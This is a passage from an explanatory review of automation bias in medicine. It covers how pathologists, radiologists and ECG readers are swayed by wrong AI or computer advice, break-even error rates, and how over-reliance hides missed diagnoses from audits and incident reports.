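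The evidence on earned trust is mostly indirect. In Skitka's first experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation. As a group, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but they had no comparison group that started with mistakes, so their experiment can't show how much the correct start contributed.

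### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 28 pathology experts, who examine tissue samples under the microscope. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with a real AI program's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had to answer within ten seconds.

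The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the software:

weight of advice = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the software's figure)

If an expert first estimated 20%, the software estimated 40% and the expert then changed their estimate to 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average was 0.51, so the experts gave the software's estimate about as much weight as their own. A separate statistical model gave a similar result.

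Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but they also cite research suggesting that about half is the right weight to give a well-intentioned, independent adviser. More worryingly, the software still influenced the experts, though less strongly, when its figure was further from the truth than their own first estimate. Even this doesn't clearly distinguish anchoring from sensible use of advice, because the experts could not be sure which figures were bad. A better test would show the same advice to some readers before they look at the image and to others afterwards.

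The evidence on time pressure is a little clearer. The weight given to the software rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. There were 19 harmful changes of mind in each condition. Those made under the countdown ended further from the truth (by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown on each image also poorly imitates a real working day, when the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

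Experts with longer careers relied on the software less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the software relied on it more, so a department can't assume that a confident reader has checked its advice.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

With a real program, the important comparison is between the mistakes it corrects and the mistakes it causes. Rosbach and colleagues found that the software led experts to move 67 of 560 estimates across 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a certain genetic test. The software corrected a mistake in 29 of these estimates and caused one in the other 38.

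The experts' average accuracy nevertheless improved. Without the countdown, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the software. Both results can be true because the average includes every small improvement, while the other count includes only changes that cross 25%, which matter far more to a patient whose test depends on that threshold.

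The 38 harmful changes are 7% of the 560 estimates, and an earlier review that the researchers cite found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties. The chance that wrong advice misleads an expert must be higher than 7%, because the estimates include many in which the software was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But some experts would probably have changed their answer on a second look even without the software.

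A Romanian study of trainee radiologists found a more favourable balance of helpful to harmful changes. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging to rate 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the residents saw their first ratings together with the output of a commercial program. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). Of these, 131 moved closer to the joint opinion of two experts, 80 moved further away and five did neither.

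Residents mostly changed their ratings in the direction the software suggested. When it indicated high suspicion, they raised 63 ratings and lowered three. When it found nothing, they lowered 67 and raised 12. Among breasts that the experts thought suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, the share that residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72% to 82%. Exact agreement with the experts across all breasts hardly changed, rising from 46.6% to 47.6%.

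The residents' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Confidence increased in 372 readings and fell in 57. In most of these readings the rating stayed the same. Residents usually explained the change by saying that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and rarely by saying that it had shown them something they had overlooked. The first reason is odd, because a resident who keeps the same rating has not overruled their own judgement. They may have meant that it reassured them that the software's result matched theirs. If so, some of them were probably making the double-counting mistake from the MIT experiment.

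Cîrlig and colleagues did not plant any errors. They also had no group that read the images twice without the software, so some of the changes and added confidence may come from the second look. Showing residents their earlier ratings probably discouraged them from changing their minds. The experts' opinion is not proof of cancer, so the study can't show whether patients would have been better off.

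### When help turns into harm

A simple formula combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If *e* is the share of cases in which the software is wrong, then:

assisted accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

In the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, or 30%. The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the advice was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong, which gives an overall accuracy of about 71% (0.7 × 82.3% + 0.3 × 45.5%).

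The software helps only if assisted accuracy is higher than the accuracy of the same readers working alone. Setting the two equal gives the break-even error rate:

break-even *e* = (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

Because the experiment included no unaided readings, the unaided accuracy has to be an assumption. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 78% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the result is:

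(82.3 − 78) ÷ (82.3 − 45.5) = 4.3 ÷ 36.8 = 11.7%

Right advice gains these readers only 4.3 percentage points and wrong advice loses them 32.5, so they need between seven and eight correct suggestions to make up for each wrong one. The software would therefore help them if it were wrong in fewer than about 12% of cases and harm them if it were wrong more often.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumption about unaided accuracy.

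| Assumed unaided accuracy | Break-even, inexperienced | Break-even, moderately experienced | Break-even, very experienced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 75% | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| 78% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 80% | Never helps | 2% | 6% |

If the very experienced readers' unaided accuracy were 75% instead of 78%, they could tolerate an error rate of 20%. Inexperienced readers seem to tolerate fewer errors in every row, but they would probably be less accurate on their own and so belong in a higher row of the table. They have more to gain from right advice but also more to lose from wrong advice, and a hospital can't tell which effect is larger without measuring its own readers' unaided accuracy.

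The formula also treats readers' accuracy with right and wrong advice as fixed, but both probably depend on *e*. Readers may become wary of software that often makes mistakes and careless with software that rarely does. The kind of mistake matters too, because researchers can attach wrong advice to an easy image, where a reader has a good chance of noticing it, while real software may make more of its errors on difficult images, where the reader is also more likely to be wrong. The formula does not count time either, and the radiologists in the MIT experiment took longer with the software than without it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the software or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with the software.

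Most seriously, the formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which can be misleading. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations. With a threshold of 9 on Transpara's ten-point scale, 10.8% of results were false positives and 0.12% were false negatives. With a threshold of 3, false positives rose to 72% and false negatives fell to 0.02%. The total error rate is far higher at the lower threshold, although the software misses only a sixth as many cancers.

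The same problem affects the combined accuracy of the reader and the software. Suppose that among 10,000 women, a program helps radiologists find five more cancers but also leads them to recall 20 more healthy women. Accuracy falls because the radiologists make 15 more wrong decisions overall. Yet one in five of the extra recalls finds a cancer, about the usual rate in breast screening, so most screening services would probably accept the exchange. A service might well refuse a program that prevented 100 false alarms but caused three missed cancers, even though it would raise accuracy.

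Even a formula that weighted each error by its seriousness would describe only the average patient. Alberdi and colleagues warn that software can reduce the risk for most patients while raising it for a particular group, such as people of a certain age or ethnic background. If the software often misses a type of tumour that is more common in one group, and readers search unmarked images less carefully, that group could be worse off than without the software.

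## How wrong advice changes the reading of ECGs

ECG machines have printed a diagnosis on the trace for decades, so researchers could study how wrong advice affects doctors long before neural networks came into use in radiology. A doctor may well read the printed diagnosis before looking at the waves.

### Residents and the printed diagnosis

*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) describes a randomised crossover trial in which 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) read 23 ECGs. Each resident worked both with and without the machine's printed interpretation, and graders compared the residents' findings with those of cardiologists.

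| The machine's interpretation | Findings read correctly without it | Findings read correctly with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Correct advice clearly improved accuracy, but the loss of accuracy from wrong advice could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that residents copied the machine's mistakes. They agreed with a wrong interpretation 67.7% of the time when they could see it and 34.6% of the time when they could not. Accuracy probably fell by less than agreement rose, because some residents would have misread the ECG anyway and the machine's interpretation only replaced one mistake with another.

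The 34.6% matters for interpreting other studies because a resident who makes the same mistake as the program has not necessarily copied it. The same ECG can mislead both. In this trial, about half of the agreement with wrong advice would have occurred without the advice.

### The same reading but a different treatment

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked residents how they would treat a patient with chest pain. At teaching conferences, 105 residents heard about the case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, which did not establish a heart attack, but some also included a false computer interpretation. According to the blog post *Article review* (2010), this interpretation suggested an injury or infarct and had "ACUTE MI", meaning a heart attack, on two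 lines.

The residents classified the ECG as normal, nondiagnostic, or diagnostic of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) or infarct. They then chose between urgent revascularisation (reopening the artery) and two levels of drug treatment. The right answers were "nondiagnostic" and the lower level of drug treatment.

The false interpretation had no significant effect on how residents classified the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, an invasive procedure, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, those who saw the false interpretation were about twice as likely to recommend the procedure (54% compared with 25%).

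One possible explanation is that the answer form was too coarse to show the printout's effect on the reading. A resident who is 60% sure of ischaemia and one who is 95% sure tick the same box, but the second has much more reason to send the patient for a procedure. The printout may have made residents more confident without changing which box they ticked. Some residents may also not have wanted to be the doctor who ignored a printed warning of a heart attack.

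The trial used a single ECG and a written patient case, so the size of the effect may not apply to other cases. With only 105 residents, the trial could also have missed a modest effect on how they read the ECG. The comparison among residents who saw ischaemia barely reached statistical significance, so the comparison of all residents (30% against 10%) is better evidence.

Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies that measure only readings will underestimate the effect of wrong advice. This is a particular problem for ECGs because doctors combine the trace with symptoms, blood tests and how ill the patient looks, and wrong advice can change how much weight they give the trace. It is probably less of a problem in breast screening, where the category the reader assigns largely determines whether the woman comes back for tests. Studies of readings can also overstate the harm, since a doctor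 who misreads an ECG may correct the mistake after seeing a normal blood test, before treating the patient. Researchers have to record the treatment as well as the reading to find out whether such studies understate or overstate the harm.

### Thirty fellows and 9,000 readings

The largest experiment was at the University Hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, recruited 15 junior fellows in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. On average they were in their third year of postgraduate training, and all worked regularly in the emergency department. A second paper, *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), analyses the same 9,000 readings, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

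Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs under three conditions, four weeks apart. In one, they had no suggested diagnosis and wrote their own. In another, each ECG came with one suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong half the time, and the fellow could confirm it or write something else. In the third, each ECG came with four suggestions, exactly one of which was right. Half the fellows began without suggestions and half began with single suggestions. Everyone did the four-suggestion condition last.

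| Result | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed with a right suggestion | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong suggestion | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong suggestion | 43.2% | 59.0% |
| Confidence in correct readings, right suggestion | 8.40 out of 10 | 7.47 out of 10 |
| Confidence in correct readings, wrong suggestion | 7.76 out of 10 | 7.05 out of 10 |

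The two groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but the cardiology fellows did better when it was wrong, much as experienced radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. However, the difference in agreement with wrong suggestions (30.7% against 42.3%) could be due to chance, because there were only 15 fellows in each group. The falls in accuracy come from the second paper, whose summary doesn't give the baseline, so they are more useful for comparing the groups than for judging the absolute harm.

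Fellows who rejected a wrong suggestion could still misread the ECG, because they had to supply the right diagnosis themselves. The agreement rates therefore understate how often a patient would have been misdiagnosed.

Fellows were more accurate overall with single suggestions than with none, even though half of the suggestions were wrong. By the break-even formula, software would have to be wrong more than half the time before it lowered their overall accuracy, a much higher limit than the estimates for radiologists. But the experiment probably exaggerates the gain from right advice, because confirming a complete, correctly worded diagnosis is easier than writing one. Overall accuracy also doesn't reflect that 23 of the 100 ECGs showed life-threatening conditions, where a mistake could matter most.

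A single suggestion made fellows slightly more confident in their correct readings. Those who read the ECG correctly despite a wrong suggestion were less confident than those given a correct one, which suggests that they noticed the conflict. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy throughout, and *Automation bias in medicine* found that it was even less reliable when the suggestion was wrong. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others when they made dangerous mistakes.

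The researchers then tried to use the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty to predict whether a reading was correct. Their best model was right 64.7% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. Checking only the readings that doctors were unsure about would therefore not let a department find the ones where wrong advice had misled them.

Fellows did better with four suggestions than with none, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that machines print several diagnoses to discourage doctors from anchoring on one. The experiment only modestly supports this recommendation. One of the four suggestions was always right, which made the task a multiple-choice test, but a real program's list may omit the right answer. The fellows were also seeing the same ECGs for the third time, although they had received no feedback.

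### False atrial fibrillation in real patients

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs, from 382 patients, and the researchers used patients' records to trace the consequences of these errors.

The doctor who ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake in 92 of the 382 patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients started inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The false reading also led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation in 43 patients. That diagnosis is hard to overturn, because a later normal ECG is compatible with it.

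These figures are sometimes greatly overstated. Bittencourt (2025), in the editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, says that doctors left more than two-thirds of the false diagnoses in a 2004 study uncorrected, but the figure in that study, by Bogun and colleagues, is 24%.

The Swedish primary care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined the same problem with a later program. The two studies are easier to compare when their results are given per 1,000 patients whom the computer labelled as having the rhythm disorder.

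| Per 1,000 patients with the label | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label wrong | 352 | 90 |
| Wrong and left uncorrected | 85 | 36 |
| Given inappropriate drugs | 36 | 12 |
| Share of errors left uncorrected | 24% | 40% |

The Swedish program mislabelled about a quarter as many patients as the earlier one, and a third as many received inappropriate drugs. Inappropriate treatment fell less than mislabelling partly because the Swedish doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors. If they had corrected errors as often as the earlier doctors, about 22 patients per 1,000 would have kept a false label instead of 36. Doctors may check better software less carefully, but the lower correction rate is only weak evidence of this, because the doctors, patients and programs all differed, and a better program's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

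Neither study can show how many of the uncorrected errors were due to automation bias, because the same doctors didn't also read the same traces without the label. The residents' unaided mistakes in 2003 suggest that some doctors would have wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation anyway. Both studies also began with ECGs on which the machine had reported the disorder, so they can't show how often doctors overlook it when the machine reports a normal rhythm. ECG researchers have paid much less attention to these omission errors than to false diagnoses.

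### Newer programs and thin evidence

The programs in the older studies used written rules, and most were less accurate than today's best neural networks. But rule-based programs are still common and still make many mistakes. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found errors in more than a third of 526 automatic readings.

Physicians at the Los Angeles hospital that Chiu and colleagues studied edited 42.2% of automated ECG reports in 2011 and 2012 but only 18.4% in 2023. The researchers suggest that improvements to the 12SL program may explain the fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the edit rate fell from 47.6% in 2015 and 2016 to 21.7% in 2019 and 2020, and version 22 of the program processed most ECGs in both periods. Different physicians may have been reading the ECGs, or the same ones may have become less inclined to edit. The edit rate alone doesn't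 show whether the program improved or physicians checked its reports less carefully.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given doctors deliberately wrong advice from a neural network that reads ECGs. The closest evidence comes from *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a network for detecting cardiomyopathy, a group of heart muscle diseases. Six cardiologists read 403 ECGs alone, then read them again at least a month later with the network's probability and yes-or-no classification.

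Of the 2,418 pairs of decisions, 317 went from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong. The cardiologists' average accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 74%, but the network alone was right 82.9% of the time. They would have done better on these ECGs by copying all of the network's answers, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice.

Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 harmful changes followed wrong advice. The network was wrong on about 69 ECGs, so the six cardiologists made about 414 readings with wrong advice. If all 100 harmful changes were among those readings, wrong advice caused a harmful change in at most 24% of them. The true share is probably lower, because some cardiologists would have changed their minds on a second look without any advice.

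The balance could be much less favourable in ordinary practice. Nearly two-thirds of the ECGs in the experiment came from patients with cardiomyopathy. In three large collections where the disease was much rarer, only 1.6% to 11% of the network's flags were correct. If clinicians followed those flags as readily as they did in the experiment, they would send many healthy people for further tests.

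Under-reliance also appeared in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, a small German experiment by Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025). They showed 23 physicians three ECGs without advice, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis. The physicians believed the advice came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, though it was always correct. They scored 56% without advice, 66% with marks and 80% with the written diagnosis. Partly correct answers earned half a point, so some of the missing 20% may reflect incomplete answers rather than rejected advice.

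Eye tracking, which worked for 18 of the physicians, gives a hint of how they used the written diagnosis. They spent 32% of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the trace when they had the diagnosis and 31% when they had no help. One might expect them to look longer at those parts if they were checking the diagnosis against the evidence. They may instead have accepted it, or understood the same waves better once they knew what to look for. An experiment with some wrong diagnoses could show which explanation is right, and Grundgeiger and colleagues call for research on less reliable advice.

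Bittencourt argues that more accurate software may increase automation bias, because doctors will come to depend on it and use it for harder tasks. That is plausible, but nobody has measured both how often a neural ECG reader errs in routine use and how often doctors catch its errors.

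## How over-reliance hides errors

If a clinician accepts a wrong reading from the software, nobody has a reason to check it, because the hospital doesn't have the two conflicting readings on file that it would have if the clinician had overruled the software. This is partly why researchers know so little about how often doctors catch mistakes by newer ECG software. The same problem affects mammograms and X-rays.

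### Agreement leaves nothing to review

Hospitals and researchers usually check reading software by reviewing the cases where it and the clinician disagree, because reviewing every case would mean reading them all again. In both the LungIMPACT trial and the NHS silent trial of chest X-rays, reviewers looked only at images where the software and the report differed.

Suppose the software labels 100 diseased patients as normal. Readers who judge the images independently catch 70 of them, but readers swayed by the "normal" label catch only 40.

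| Of 100 diseased patients the software calls normal | Independent readers | Swayed readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reader catches the disease, creating a disagreement | 70 | 40 |
| Reader misses it too, creating none | 30 | 60 |

In this invented example, auditors count 30 fewer software errors when the software sways readers, but twice as many patients go home undiagnosed. A manager who saw only the audit might conclude that the software had improved. The example's figures are close to the 71% and 39% from the small eye-tracking experiment on cancers that the software had missed.

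Disagreements between readers and the software can fall because readers catch fewer of its misses or because the software misses less. Suppose the software misses 100 findings and readers catch 70 of them, so auditors count 70 disagreements. If readers start catching only 40, the count falls to 40 and 60 misses stay hidden. If an update instead cuts the misses to 57 and readers still catch 70% of them, the count also falls to about 40, but only 17 misses stay hidden. Auditors can't tell the two cases apart from the count alone.

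Over-reliance is more likely to hide missed disease than false alarms, because a patient with a false alarm usually has another test, which finds nothing. A false diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation is one exception, since a later normal ECG can't disprove it.

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the habit of feeling reassured when the software flags nothing "AI omission trust". They argue that it grows as the software proves reliable, and that when a miss comes to light, the incident record shows a clinician's oversight and nothing about the software. The paper proposes this idea but does not test it. The claim about incident records also depends on the system, because software that stores a score for every examination leaves evidence, although someone has to think to look for it.

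Even careful studies can treat agreement among readers as proof that a reading is correct. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs checked 3,902 examinations for bleeding inside the skull. All five readings were negative for 3,517 of these, and the researchers adjudicated only the other 385. They confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed but at least one program had flagged.

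Five readings will rarely all miss the same bleed, so it is reasonable to accept a unanimous negative as correct. But if one in 500 of the unanimous negatives contained a bleed, the study missed seven. A hospital with one radiologist and one program has much less reason to trust their agreement, especially if the radiologist saw the program's answer first.

### The "normal" tag in PRAIM

PRAIM, the non-randomised German screening study, offers a rare chance to look for this effect in routine care. Vara's software scored every woman's mammogram, including those in the control group, so it is possible to compare what radiologists found among examinations that the software considered normal. If the tag made them less careful, they should have found fewer cancers in the AI group. The raw counts from Eisemann and colleagues give these rates:

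AI group: 20 cancers ÷ 154,891 examinations = 12.9 per 100,000

Control group: 25 cancers ÷ 107,164 examinations = 23.3 per 100,000

Radiologists found cancers at a 45% lower rate in the AI group. They found 20 cancers in that group but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate, so they may have missed about 16.

This hints at over-reliance but falls well short of proof. With only 45 cancers, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time even if the tag had no effect. The groups also differed, because radiologists chose which viewer to use. A radiologist who saw something worrying in a tagged examination in Vara's viewer might well have switched to the usual software for a closer look. If the other reader was also using the usual software, that cancer would then count towards the control group. The researchers statistically corrected their main results for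 such differences, but not these counts.

What happened before the cancer diagnoses also complicates the picture.

| Per 100,000 examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5,186 | 5,089 |
| Recalled | 1,230 | 1,084 |
| Biopsied | 53 | 80 |
| Cancer found | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Radiologists sent slightly more of these women to a consensus meeting and recalled slightly more. If they had simply trusted the tag, they would have sent fewer to consensus. They may have questioned the wrong examinations, or the AI group may have had fewer cancers to find. Often only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer, which would also weaken any effect of the tag.

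Even if the tag did cause 16 missed cancers, the safety net led to 204 diagnoses in the same group, so the software would still have helped far more women than it harmed. Counting interval cancers among the tagged women would be a better test, but Eisemann and colleagues expect that to take two to three years. MASAI has already counted its interval cancers and found no excess with AI.

Hidden misses also affect estimates of how many cancers would be lost if radiologists stopped reading the tagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, slightly below the 17.6% increase when radiologists read everything. But this calculation counts a cancer as lost only if a radiologist found it. The less carefully radiologists looked at tagged examinations, the fewer cancers they found and the safer it seems to leave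 those examinations unread. If they had trusted the tag completely, leaving those examinations unread would have appeared to miss no cancers.

### Two readers with the same advice

Double reading works because the second reader can catch what the first missed, so the two must make different mistakes. Suppose the software labels 100 diseased patients as normal. If two readers work independently without seeing that label and each catches 70% of the patients, the first misses 30 and the second misses nine of those. If both see the label and each catches only 40%, together they miss 36, provided their errors are still independent. If the label misleads them about the same patients, they miss 60, because the second reader catches none of the patients the first missed.

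Two human readers are never fully independent, because a cancer that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. Giving both readers the same automated advice makes their mistakes more alike.

It can also ruin a standard way of estimating how many cases everyone missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For a radiologist and a program, the estimate is:

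missed by both = (found only by the radiologist × found only by the program) ÷ found by both

Suppose 1,000 people have cancer and the service tests everyone either reader flags. The program flags 900 of them, and an independent radiologist finds 70% of the cancers. Both find 630, only the program finds 270 and only the radiologist finds 70. The formula estimates that both missed 70 × 270 ÷ 630 = 30, which is correct.

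Suppose the radiologist sees the program's output first, accepts 810 of its 900 correct flags and catches 40 of the 100 cancers it missed. The formula then gives 40 × 90 ÷ 810, or about four, as the number of cancers both missed, when the true number is 60. The method assumes independent readings, so it fails when the program's output influences the radiologist, which is the situation a hospital worried about over-reliance would want to investigate.

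Researchers in Victoria, Australia, simulated the effect of automation bias on whole screening pathways, using 149,105 past examinations. They assumed that readers who disagree with the software switch to its answer in a fixed share of cases, whether or not it is right. For a single reader, that assumption leads to a simple formula, in which *s* is the share of disagreements where the reader gives way:

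assisted sensitivity = (1 − *s*) × reader's own sensitivity + *s* × software's sensitivity

The average radiologist had a sensitivity of 66.3%, compared with 75.0% for the software. A radiologist who deferred to the software half the time would therefore reach about 70.7%. Automation bias helps a single reader here because the software is more sensitive than the average radiologist.

Two radiologists and an arbitrator together reached a sensitivity of 79.8%, compared with 75.0% for the software. If all three defer to the software, their sensitivity falls towards 75.0% and the service loses the benefit of having several readers. The same bias can therefore be useful in countries where one radiologist reads each image, such as the United States, but harmful in countries where two do.

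Where the software sits in the workflow affects how much harm over-reliance can do. When it replaced the second reader and only the arbitrator could see its output, sensitivity was 82.3% without automation bias. The result fell below that of ordinary double reading only once the arbitrator deferred to the software in roughly 30% of disagreements. In a triage pathway, indiscriminate deference made little difference, but sensitivity could fall to about 73% if readers deferred only when the software was wrong.

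These results depend on how the simulation represents bias. Real readers may defer to the software most on difficult images, where it is also more likely to be wrong.

Radiologists can influence each other too. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four second readers the marks that a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial program, had made on mammograms from 220 women. In 52 readings, the first reader had missed a cancer. The second reader caught it in 20 and missed it in 32. No second readers worked without the marks, so the study can't show how many of the 32 they would have caught on their own.

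Second readers were more sceptical of the program than of their colleagues. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the program. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. This is evidence against the idea that radiologists defer to software more than to people. But the difference came mainly from false marks, which a reader can examine and dismiss, and a cancer the program misses has no mark to examine.

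### When assisted reports become the truth

Hospitals often measure a program's accuracy against radiologists' signed reports. Once radiologists can see the program's advice while writing those reports, the hospital is partly comparing the program with its own output.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and the program flags 900 of them, a true sensitivity of 90%. Radiologists accept all the correct flags and catch some of the other 100 patients. They report the rest as normal, so auditors who check the program against those reports count its misses as correct answers.

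Measured sensitivity with independent readers: 900 ÷ (900 + 70) = 92.8%

Measured sensitivity with swayed readers: 900 ÷ (900 + 40) = 95.7%

The program seems to have improved by three percentage points, although it hasn't changed and 30 more patients have gone undiagnosed.

The same reports may later become training labels. The 60 patients whose disease everyone missed are now archived as healthy. A network trained on that archive may learn to call similar images normal, and radiologists who trust it will sign more reports that miss disease. Developers can break this loop with evidence from outside the report, such as the later screening rounds that Vara's developers used.

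Reports written without the software also contain errors, which can make a program look worse than it is. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* examined 11 chest X-rays on which a program had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. CT scans confirmed seven of these fractures, which the main analysis had counted as false alarms. The researchers chose the 11 cases as illustrations, so seven in 11 is not an error rate.

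*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference standard can change a result. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once with a program's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. The program was deliberately mediocre, at 70% accuracy, and its developers had trained it on labels from the same public archive that supplied the X-rays.

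The program raised the students' accuracy against the archive's labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a clearly significant gain. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the X-rays without seeing the labels. The panel found 23 of the 50 too doubtful to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

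Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful X-rays. On these, seeing the program's answer led students to change 116 answers towards the archive's label and 26 away from it. The program had learned the archive's way of labelling borderline knees, and the students picked this up from its answers, so it isn't clear that their higher scores reflect better diagnosis.

The archive's labels also concealed some over-reliance. The panel found arthritis in five knees that were labeled healthy in the archive, and the program had also labeled two of those healthy. Students agreed with the program on these two in 51 readings, which counted as correct under the archive's labels but as over-reliance under the panel's. On the other three knees, the program had been right and the archive apparently wrong, so readings that agreed with the program changed from over-reliance to correct under the panel's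 labels.

The study is only indirect evidence about contaminated hospital records, because its readers were teenagers and no AI had helped write the archive's labels. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the program and the archive shared a tendency to miss disease. The panel is also an uncertain standard, since its members' first gradings agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale. Still, the experiment shows that a program can appear more helpful when the people scoring it use labels from the same source as its training data.

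### What brings a hidden miss to light

To find a shared miss, a hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on either of the original readings.

| Evidence | Typical wait | What it can still overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded re-reading of agreed normal cases | Days to weeks | Disease that the new reader also misses |
| Coronary angiography | Hours to days | Patients whom nobody sent for it |
| A later scan | Days to many months | Patients who never have one |
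| Interval cancers | Up to two or three years | Cancers without symptoms before the next screen |
| The next screening round | Two or three years | Women who do not return |

Blinded re-reading is the fastest of these methods that a hospital can arrange itself. A new reader looks at a random sample of cases that the software and the clinician both called normal, without knowing what either had decided. Finding enough misses is difficult. If 10,000 agreed normal X-rays contain 60 hidden misses, a sample of 500 will contain about three, and a reader who catches 70% will find about two. In breast screening, where cancer is much rarer, the sample would need to be far larger.

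Angiography shows whether an artery is blocked much more reliably than rereading the ECG, but doctors decide which patients get it. In the Bolzano study of patients without ST elevation, only 283 of 1,490 had angiography. If a reassuring ECG result makes doctors less likely to order angiography, they are also less likely to find out when that result was wrong.

Later scans and diagnoses can reveal errors, but not systematically. LungIMPACT found 33 lung cancers in patients whose X-ray both the qXR software and the radiologist or radiographer had called normal. Reviewing disagreements between the software and the clinician could not have found these cases. The researchers found them by following the patients' records, and half of the patients waited 177 days or more for a diagnosis.

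Interval cancers are the most complete evidence in breast screening because a woman with a lump will usually see a doctor whatever her mammogram showed. By the time these cancers have been counted, though, the hospital may be using different software. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months of screening.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports could bring errors to light sooner, but only if someone notices the errors. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's incident database and the safety notices of regulators in 18 European countries for reports about 903 AI devices, most of them for radiology, and found none for 826. Of those 826 devices, 22 were later recalled, out of 43 recalls in total. The search relied on matching names and may have missed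 some reports, but a lack of reports does not show that a device is safe.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in the FDA's database for 823 AI devices. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, which leaves under 20 reports for all the rest. Of the two products with the most reports, one identifies microbes and the other measures blood sugar, and their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional.

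Babic and colleagues describe a report in the database about a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow, a system for analysing blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed severe chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a catheter examination. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Without the chest pain and the second scan, the error would probably have gone unreported.

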